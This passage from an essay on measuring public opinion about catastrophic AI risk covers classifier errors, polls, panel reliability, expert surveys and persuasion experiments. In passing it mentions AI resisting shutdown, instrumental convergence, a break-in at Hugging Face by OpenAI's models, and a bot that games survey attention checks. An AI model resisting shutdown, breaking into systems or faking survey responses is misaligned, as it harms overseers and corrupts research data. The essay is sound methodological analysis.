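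Errors can also create a trend where none exists. If the true share stays at 10 percent while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the observed share rises from 12.5 to 17 percent. This could easily happen with AI risk, because once newspapers start using words like "superintelligence" in passing, a classifier that associates those words with explanations will produce more false positives. Researchers should therefore estimate error rates separately for each period and use the same version of the model for old and new texts.

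The correction is very sensitive to specificity when the feature is rare. If specificity were 0.87 instead of 0.90, the same observed figures would imply that the feature's prevalence more than tripled, from 3 to 10 percent. If a check of 100 articles that lack the feature finds 10 false alarms, the 95 percent confidence interval for specificity is roughly 0.83 to 0.94, which is too wide to distinguish a doubling from a tripling.

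### Wrong conclusions and hand-coded samples

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to false findings. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, producing 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels support, so some of the errors may be the human coders' own. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But a model's accuracy explained only 8 percent of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1 percent. Error rates were highest, approaching 70 percent, for results close to the threshold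 of statistical significance.

By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no effect existed. A campaigner or a sceptic could use the same method to get the result they wanted when testing whether debate about AI had improved. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

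A hand-coded random sample offers better protection. In the simplest form of design-based correction, the researcher lets the model label every text, has people code a random sample, and uses the average difference between them to adjust the total:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + average of (human code − model code) in the sample

Suppose the model marks 20 percent of 1,000 articles as explaining a mechanism. In a random sample of 100 of those articles, the model marks 20 and people mark 14. The average difference between the human and model labels is −0.06, so the corrected share is 14 percent. Unlike the formula based on sensitivity and specificity, this correction does not assume that error rates measured elsewhere also hold for these articles.

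The adjustment removes bias but may not add much precision. If the model made 12 errors in that sample (9 false alarms and 3 misses), the corrected share has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 100 human codes alone would give 3.3, so labelling the other 900 articles by machine added very little precision. If the model made only 2 errors, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points, and the model would be well worth using.

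Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off between false positives and missed effects. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when human and machine labels were mixed without correction. Corrections that reduced false positives to the intended level increased the share of real effects that researchers missed, by as much as 60 percentage points.

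Human coders need about 300 articles from each period to detect a rise from 7 to 14 percent. Two people could read that many in a few weeks, so a study of whether news coverage of catastrophic AI risk now contains more reasoning may not need a model. Models are more useful for coding millions of posts, or for finding rare passages that people then read.

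## What polls show about concern and priority

Codebooks and quality scores cover only people who write or speak in public. Surveys also reach the majority who never publish anything about AI. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told one pollster that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, while 1 percent told another that computers or technology were the country's most important problem. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The first measures prompted concern, the worry people express when a question names the risk. The second measures salience, how readily people name an issue as important without a prompt or rank it above others.

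### Belief in extinction and voters' priorities

The US magazine The Argument asked the same 3,008 registered voters both kinds of question in a poll between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

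If 27 percent of voters expect extinction and 25 percent expect it without ranking AI as a top issue, only about 2 percent expect extinction and also rank AI highly. That is roughly 7 percent of those who expect extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both figures approximate, but voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

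The headline's "don't care" overstates the poll's finding. Someone may put the cost of living first because they expect extinction to be decades away, or because no candidate offers a way to prevent it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their lives. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade gave little sign of how much the ruling would hurt Republicans in 2022. If the comparison holds, a disaster could quickly make AI a leading issue, even among people whose opinion of the risk had not changed.

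Gallup's open question is a harder test because respondents don't choose from a list. Interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sort the answers into categories. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) shows that "advancement of computers/technology" never exceeded 1 percent between January and July. In the July poll, which interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 4 points, it was below 0.5 percent, or fewer than six people. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives 1 percent for both August and September. The government and poor leadership came first in September with 30 percent.

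Gallup's September survey only partly tested whether Coxon's resignation made AI more salient. It began on the 1st, a week before Coxon's post, and Gallup usually interviews for about two weeks, so many respondents had probably answered before the post. The October and November surveys are better tests. On 29 October, seven weeks after the post, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, not AI, led voters' priorities.

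A change from under 0.5 to 1 percent is too small to distinguish from chance, which can move such a low figure by about 0.8 points in either direction in a sample of this size. A rise to 3 or 4 percent would be clear. The question is also a demanding test of concern. Crime, terrorism and the environment each drew 1 percent in September as well, and Americans are clearly not indifferent to crime. Gallup may also count fear of losing a job to AI under unemployment. A researcher with access to the original answers could count how many mention AI, and how many of those mention a catastrophe.

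### How wording changes the majority

Three large polls measured Americans' views of AI's dangers in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". For Politico, the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 points, and asked how large the risk was rather than how concerned they were. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

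| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Very or somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Very concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 38% |
| Politico, September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
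| The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September | Almost certain | 17% |

The two majorities in the table depend on the mildest answers that count as worry. Without "somewhat concerned" and "moderate", the worried share in both September polls is a little under two-fifths. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, is therefore wrong about Politico's results. A person who sees a moderate risk may not be terrified, and one survey cannot show a change over time.

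The Argument's figure may be lower partly because its poll covered only registered voters and took place before the Hugging Face disclosure and Coxon's post. "Likely" is also a much stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could, without contradiction, tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, tell Politico that the risk is moderate and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

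In the third September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That description covers harms milder than extinction, such as a single fatal accident, so the result is weak evidence that most Americans worry about catastrophe.

Even the word "concerned" gives different results in different formats. In March 2026, 80 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. Less than two weeks later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 adults to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list. Only 47 percent chose "concerned", while 54 percent chose "cautious". Quinnipiac used telephone interviews and YouGov an online panel, which may account for some of the difference. The format probably accounts for most of it, because people with mild doubts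 could call themselves cautious in YouGov's survey but had to call themselves "somewhat concerned" in Quinnipiac's.

YouGov's regular question on extinction is also ambiguous. It asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. Some respondents will take this to mean how much they worry, given how likely they think it is, and others will take it to mean how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand may answer "very concerned" because the outcome is so terrible, while a fatalist who puts it at one in three may answer "not very". A change in the overall result could therefore come from a change in beliefs about probability or in feelings about the outcome.

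Pollsters can avoid this problem by asking separately how worried people are and how likely they think extinction is. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did this in April 2023 when it surveyed 2,444 US adults, using a poll partly modelled on YouGov's. It asked how worried they were about AI's negative effects and, separately, how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 and within 50 years. Repeating these questions would show whether people had come to think extinction was more likely or had only become more worried.

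Respondents may also have different catastrophes in mind. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Much of the worry about human survival may therefore be about terrorists or governments rather than the runaway systems that Coxon described.

Labels that researchers add after the interviews can also mislead. The summer edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China". The spring edition, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the same answers as being about "relations between the United States and China". A person might expect AI to help the US compete with China and to harm relations between the two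 countries as a result.

### Trends in repeated questions

Because wording matters this much, a trend is only trustworthy if the question stays the same. Few questions about AI have been repeated with the same wording. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single point in time. The table lists the repeated questions most relevant to catastrophic risk.

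| Question | Readings |
|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023), 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: the same question, conservatives | 45% (2023), 44% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Annenberg: AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
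| Gallup: computers or technology as the most important problem | 1% (April 2026), under 0.5% (July), 1% (September) |

The March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good had grown by 11 points in a year. On balance, 7 of those points came from people who previously had no opinion, and only 4 from people who had expected more good than harm and changed their minds. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, and the margin of error is 3.3 points.

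The September figure was 2 points lower than March's, well within the margin of error, so the largest burst of attention to date had no visible effect on answers to this question. The extinction warnings may still have registered, since the question is about everyday life. Someone who finds a chatbot useful every day can still come to fear what its successors might do.

Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points each time. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, the share expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. The small drop in the table therefore did not come from different people answering, and it may not have been a real drop.

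Neither series includes a question about extinction. Measuring how the events of September affected beliefs about extinction would require asking the same question shortly before 8 September, soon afterwards, and again once the coverage had faded.

### Why liberals and conservatives diverged

Liberals and conservatives have diverged on the only question in the table that mentions the end of humanity. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a 19-point rise among liberals since then and no clear change among conservatives. If each survey included about 300 liberals, chance could explain a difference of roughly 8 points, so the rise among liberals is almost certainly real. Worry among conservatives could have risen or fallen by several points without the surveys detecting it.

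One explanation is cue-taking, in which people adopt the position of politicians they trust without examining the argument. Democrats led the reaction to Coxon, and President Trump has played down the risk. Cue-taking alone should have made conservatives less worried, but in Politico's poll, 60 percent of Trump's 2024 voters still saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's.

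Persuasion by arguments and incidents has the opposite difficulty, because conservatives also heard about the Hugging Face break-in and some of them should have become more worried. Perhaps some did, while Trump's dismissals reassured about as many others. The arguments may also have reached conservatives from people they did not want to believe. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told respondents to worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

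A change of president could also have raised liberals' concern without any cue or new argument. In 2023 the Biden administration was responsible for overseeing AI, and a liberal who trusted it and distrusts its successor has reason to think the danger has grown. Annenberg's spring survey partly supports this. In it, 73 percent of Democrats said Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI, and 68 percent of Republicans said she would have done a worse one. The parties were even further apart on the economy, at 84 and 81 percent. Roughly a fifth of each party thought the two would have regulated AI about equally well, twice the share that thought so about the economy.

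The partisan division shrinks when a question mentions no politician. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, although for Republicans this meant criticising their own president's administration. The parties differ more in how concerned they are than in whether they are concerned at all. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned. Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. That result combines worries about many subjects, so the parties could still be split over extinction.

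Most plausibly, incidents, arguments and distrust of the administration all made liberals more worried, while incidents pushed conservatives towards worry and their party's leaders pushed them away from it. Surveys from 2023 and 2026 cannot prove this. YouGov's surveys from the years between would help, since a jump in worry in early 2025 would point to Trump's return and a jump in late 2026 to the warnings. Better still, a pollster could run an experiment that shows everyone the same warning but attributes it at random to Sanders, Cruz, a scientist or nobody. If liberals became more worried only when the warning was attributed to Sanders, they would be following a cue.

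### What people would give up

Trade-off questions measure priority by asking whether people would give something up for safety. In September, Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. It found 86 percent in favour and 9 percent opposed.

Many respondents to Quinnipiac's question would see slower development as a benefit, so their answers don't necessarily show a willingness to make sacrifices. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found in October that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

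Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing it because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause, 31 percent preferred to continue, and about a fifth chose neither. Because each option included a reason, people who wanted a pause but thought today's AI was far from good enough had no suitable answer.

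Adding a middle option changes the result again. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also found that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it. Some of the 48 percent who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

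None of these questions specifies what the respondent would personally have to give up. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, made a similar point about polls on a universal basic income, which could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000. Support for restrictions may have limits, since voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in every industry it covered except software engineering and manufacturing.

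A better design gives each respondent one price at random. Suppose a poll asks about a safety rule that would add nothing, $10 or $50 a month to the cost of AI services, and finds support of 85, 60 and 30 percent (invented figures). If support falls in a straight line between $10 and $50, half the public would accept an added cost of about $23. If that figure rose to $35 in the same survey a year later, people would be giving the risk more priority, even if the share who call themselves concerned had not changed or had fallen. Other versions could replace the added cost with delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead in AI.

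### Whether warnings of extinction mobilise people

In The Argument's poll, voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue. This fits the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that warnings of extinction do not mobilise people.

Support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on fear of extinction either. In its first round of testing, Engagious found that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals in its material include a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on AI chips. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 86 percent backed independent safety standards. Even if everyone who was concerned backed the standards, the other 13 points must have come from the 27 percent who did not express concern, so at least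 48 percent of that group were also in favour.

A campaigner who only wants stricter rules may therefore not need to mention extinction. But people may want rules because of fraud, job losses or distrust of AI companies, so large majorities for regulation are not evidence that the public has accepted the case for catastrophic risk.

The message that Engagious tested appealed to the authority of AI company leaders, and in September 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. Doubt about their sincerity is a smaller obstacle, since about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders meant their warnings and 26 percent saw the warnings as marketing. Conservatives might respond better to a message that explained how an AI system might escape control, or to one from someone outside the industry.

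There is also some evidence that warnings of extinction can lead a few people to act. For example, the Siliconversations video prompted viewers to email their representatives, but these viewers had chosen to watch a channel about AI, so their response is weak evidence about the general public. A campaign can still change policy with a few persistent supporters, whom a national poll of 1,000 people would hardly detect.

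To test the claim properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, and then record what they do over the following months. Joining a group or attending a meeting would be better evidence of mobilisation than a stronger answer on a five-point scale.

### Volunteers and AI-generated respondents

Many online polls draw on people who sign up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. These opt-in samples are cheap and fast to collect, but they may differ from the public in ways that weighting by age, sex or education cannot correct. For example, people who spend more time online may have seen more of September's warnings.

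The margin of error does not account for this problem, and sometimes it also leaves out the effect of weighting. Public First's margin of 2.2 points is what the textbook formula gives for a purely random sample of 2,064 people. Annenberg, whose panel members come from a random sample, reports that weighting makes its margin about 1.3 times as large as that formula gives. A similar adjustment would raise Public First's margin to about 2.8 points, which still would not account for how it found its respondents.

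AI has added a more serious threat to polling. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated survey-taker that answered consistently as an invented person and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, the trick questions pollsters use to catch bots and careless respondents. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

Some common safeguards for survey quality could give AI-generated responses more influence. *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank, used online panels and weighted respondents partly by whether they passed attention checks. This is sensible when the main danger is inattentive people, but if passing increases a respondent's weight, a program like Westwood's would count for more than a tired person who fails the checks.

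The damage depends on how many fake respondents there are and what they answer:

observed share = (1 − f) × share among real people + f × share among fake respondents

Here f is the fraction of the sample that is fake. Suppose 10 percent of real people think extinction almost certain, and someone instructs the fake respondents to always choose that answer. The poll would show 10.9 percent if 1 percent of the sample were fake, and 14.5 percent if 5 percent were. If the fake fraction grew from 1 to 5 percent between surveys, the poll would therefore show a rise of 3.6 points even though no real person had changed their mind. Fake respondents who chose at random from five answers would distort the result much less, raising it only to 10.5 percent when they made up 5 percent of the sample.

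Fake respondents are unlikely to have created the widespread concern about AI, because Quinnipiac also found it in March using live interviewers who called random telephone numbers. They could more easily distort trends and small percentages, such as the share of people who think extinction is almost certain. One precaution is to ask a volunteer panel and a random telephone sample the same question about extinction in the same week, and to repeat both surveys every few months. If the panel's answers start to diverge from the telephone answers, automated respondents are one possible cause, and the telephone series is the safer guide to what people think.

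## Whether opinions rest on reasons and last

Pollsters get an answer from almost everyone they interview, including people who have never thought about the question. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people around Cincinnati whether they agreed with repealing the Public Affairs Act. About a third gave an opinion, although no such law existed. Most people have heard of AI, but they are in a similar position if they first consider whether it could end humanity when an interviewer asks. The majorities who say they are concerned may therefore include many people who would answer differently next month or couldn't explain their answer.

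### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

If people had changed their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. But on one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the correlation between people's earlier and later answers was about the same over both intervals. Converse concluded that fewer than one person in five had a real and stable opinion on it, and that the others gave more or less random answers, which researchers call non-attitudes.

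Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were at fault. Someone who favoured public housing but private electricity could honestly have answered Converse's question either way, and might have answered differently each time without changing their mind. Achen reanalysed the same interviews and estimated that, after allowing for this kind of error, people's underlying opinions were very stable. Educated and politically interested people also gave answers hardly more consistent than everyone else's, although their answers should have been much more consistent if non-attitudes were the main cause of the inconsistency.

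Both explanations are plausible for AI. Many people have had little reason to form a view on extinction, and the poll questions are vague enough that respondents may picture a different catastrophe each time they are asked.

### Separating error from change with three interviews

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to use three interviews with the same people to separate measurement error from real changes of opinion. The method starts from the correlation between people's answers in each pair of interviews. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second.

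Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects differences in opinion and not noise. If it is the same in every interview, then:

observed correlation = reliability × correlation between true opinions

Call the observed correlations r12, r23 and r13. Noise reduces all three by the same factor, but real change accumulates, so r13 contains the change from both intervals. Dividing one correlation by another cancels the noise:

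reliability = r12 × r23 ÷ r13

stability from first to last interview = r13² ÷ (r12 × r23)

Suppose a pollster asks about extinction in September, December and March, and finds correlations of r12 = r23 = 0.50 and r13 = 0.45 (invented figures). Reliability is 0.25 ÷ 0.45, or 0.56, and stability is 0.2025 ÷ 0.25, or 0.81. Opinions lasted fairly well, but the question measured them badly, so the correlation of 0.45 between September and March, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that few opinions had survived the winter.

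However, high stability does not rule out non-attitudes. If a fifth of the public has fixed opinions and everyone else answers by tossing a coin each time, all three correlations are about 0.20. The formulas then give a reliability of 0.20 and a stability of 1, even though four in five people have no opinion. Low reliability can mean either a poor question or a lack of opinions. Calculating reliability separately for well-informed and poorly informed people helps to tell which, because a poor question should confuse both groups, while non-attitudes should be concentrated among the poorly informed.

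The method also assumes that opinions do not return to where they started. Suppose the three interviews took place in August, September and March, and many people became alarmed in September and then calmed down. Their March answers might correlate more strongly with their August answers (r13 = 0.50) than with their September answers (r23 = 0.40). If r12 were also 0.40, the estimated stability would be 1.56, which is impossible for a correlation. A value clearly above 1 is still informative, because a passing panic would produce one.

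Correlations don't measure changes that affect everyone equally. If everyone became one point more worried, stability would still be 1, so the researcher has to report the average answer too. The estimates are also imprecise. With 1,000 people interviewed three times, the stability of 0.81 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.16.

No survey appears to have published answers about catastrophic AI risk from three interviews with the same people. Annenberg came closest in 2026, but its two interviews didn't cover extinction and are too few to separate real changes in opinion from unreliable measurement. A correlation of 0.50 between answers in two interviews could come from a perfectly reliable question and a lot of real change, or from an unreliable question and no change.

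### How firmly people hold an opinion

A cheaper test needs only one interview. In 1981 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich and colleagues introduced a "mushiness index" based on four questions about an issue: how much it affects respondents personally, whether they have the information they need, how often they discuss it with friends and family, and how likely they are to change their mind. Respondents answer each question on a scale from 1 to 6. An opinion with low scores is "mushy", and a majority made up of such opinions could easily disappear.

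The index's weakness is that people rate themselves, and someone can feel certain because they have thought hard about a subject or because they have heard only one side of it. In *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991), Yankelovich proposed also testing whether people still hold a view once they have faced its consequences. An interviewer could ask supporters of a pause in AI development whether they would still want one if China kept going, and opponents whether they would still object after another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Both sides would need such questions, because pressing only one would make its opinions look weaker.

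### Knowledge questions

Firm opinions can still rest on very little information. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Travis M.'s report on the survey, *What concerns people about AI?*, found no relationship between reported knowledge and concern (a correlation of −0.06). Reported knowledge was also not noticeably related to concern about superintelligence.

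The participants rated their own knowledge, though, and ten of them called themselves experts, including four who chose "world class expert". A sample of 403 people recruited through an online survey platform is unlikely to include four world-class experts. Ratings this unreliable could easily hide a real relationship.

Clearer Thinking also ran an experiment that didn't depend on self-ratings. It gave 200 people a one-sentence definition of each problem and another 203 the same definition plus a fuller description. The description of superintelligence explained why such a system would resist shutdown. Average concern across all 16 problems was 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concludes that more detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern. That is probably right for large effects, but the published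 average could hide a larger effect on superintelligence alone. The result could mean that participants had already considered these arguments or that their concern never depended on arguments.

Questions with right answers are a better measure of knowledge. They should be facts that worried people and sceptics both accept, such as what researchers mean by alignment, or what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Some people will guess correctly, but a researcher can allow for this:

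share who know = (share correct − chance of guessing) ÷ (1 − chance of guessing)

If 55 percent of respondents choose the right answer out of four, about 40 percent knew it and the rest guessed (0.30 ÷ 0.75). Including a made-up treaty or technical term in the survey also shows which respondents claim to recognise everything.

### What AI experts know about the arguments

People with expertise in building AI are not always familiar with the case for catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents to seek survival and resources whatever their goals, or had heard only the name. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The abstract misreports this figure as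 the share who had heard of it.

Experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

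The evidence for that explanation is thin. People who already find the risk plausible are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. About 9 percent of the sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that supported the survey. They were much more worried and more familiar with the terms, so they may account for a good part of the correlation. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was also weak (−0.23). Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied.

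Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. Some of those who agreed may have reasoned their way to that view without knowing the term, and others may have picked it up from films. A test of jargon can't distinguish between the two groups.

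Even experts give answers that are hard to interpret. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These respondents may think the risk is real but exaggerated, or they may tend to agree with whatever a survey says.

Field then had participants read one of four short texts, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article about AI that did not discuss catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant, and the alarming texts changed opinions little more than the neutral one. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the texts' effects. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main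 cause of scepticism, a clear summary by a respected researcher should have had a more visible effect.

### Asking people why

The most direct way to find out whether an opinion rests on reasons is to ask for them. An open-ended question such as "Why do you think that?" gives respondents no list of answers to choose from, and coders can apply the same rules to the replies as to newspaper articles. A reply can explain a mechanism in a single sentence, as in "If it has a job to do, it won't let you switch it off", or rely on authority without giving a mechanism, as in "Scientists say it could kill us".

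People who consider the risk negligible should be asked the same question. When asked about misconceptions, Field's participants gave answers that are good test cases. One wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all" but gave no reason. Another argued that language models would not try to take control because they have no motivations or objectives of their own.

Suppose 60 percent of respondents say in two successive years that they are worried about extinction, while the share of those worried who explain how AI could cause it rises from 10 to 25 percent (invented figures). A poll that asked only whether people were worried would show no change, although the debate had deepened. Open-ended questions can detect this change, but they favour articulate people and those willing to type, and people sometimes invent reasons afterwards for a view they took on instinct. Online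 respondents can also paste in a chatbot's explanation. Telephone interviews prevent most pasting, and a follow-up question that raises an objection makes it harder to recite a memorised phrase.

An open question can also measure whether people connect AI with extinction at all. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, has asked Americans since 2022 to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and a later update, the share who listed AI was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the summer of 2026.

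The latest rise is larger than chance would explain in samples of about 300. However, the participants were volunteers on the survey platform Prolific, and according to the update, some did not take the questions seriously and the 34 percent figure means little by itself. The Existential Risk Observatory reports no repeat interviews with the same people, so nobody knows how many who listed AI in December would still have done so in the summer. Listing AI also suggests only that people are aware of the risk, not that they have a reason for their opinion.

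### Experiments with news items

The Observatory used the same question in two early experiments on whether news coverage changes minds. The first, in December 2022, had 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. After they read one article or watched one video, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

The second, in April 2023, had 350 American participants, 50 for each of seven items. Before and after reading or watching one item, they listed causes of extinction, estimated the probability that AI would be one, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Existential Risk Observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

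| News item | Became more aware | Average rise in estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points |
| Fox News, video and article | about 30% | about 8 and 4 points |

Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, citing participants' lower trust in Fox News. But with 50 people per item, awareness could differ by almost 20 points between two items by chance alone. The items also differed in content; the Fox video, for instance, was about the White House's response to concerns about AI.

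More seriously, participants may only have repeated what they had just seen. If someone reads an article about AI ending humanity and minutes later has to list possible causes of extinction, they can take an answer from the article. Some participants will also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Neither experiment had a control group or a later follow-up, so neither can show how much of the change was persuasion.

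To test whether an article about AI persuades readers or mainly reminds them of the danger, researchers could randomly give half the participants that article and the other half an equally alarming one about pandemics. If the second group moved pandemics up their lists of dangers as much as the first group moved AI, both articles would mainly have acted as reminders. Asking everyone again a month later, in a survey that seems unrelated, would show how much of each change remained.

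Emotion is another possible cause of the change. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It reports that fear and the credibility of the message did the most to make people think the risk was greater, and that support for regulation depended even more on conveying that regulation could work. A higher estimate produced by fear is not evidence that people have considered the argument, though fear may be an appropriate response to a real danger.

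### Delayed measurement and counterarguments

An immediate change in opinion is a poor guide to a lasting one, because effects measured on the same day tend to shrink. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people talked to an AI system or a skilled human persuader and then rated their attitudes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated them again. The AI's effect had shrunk to 14 percent of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a news item's influence faded as much as the AI's, a rise of 9 points would shrink to little more than 1. The influence of news may fade at a different rate, though, and in ordinary life further coverage can renew it.

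Experiments also require more attention than people usually give. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people with eight weeks of everyday use of a chatbot that slipped persuasion into its answers. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, or about 1 point. Attention may not explain the whole difference, since hidden persuasion may be weaker for other reasons. But someone scrolling past a warning about AI is closer to the eight-week condition than to a paid experiment that requires reading to the end.

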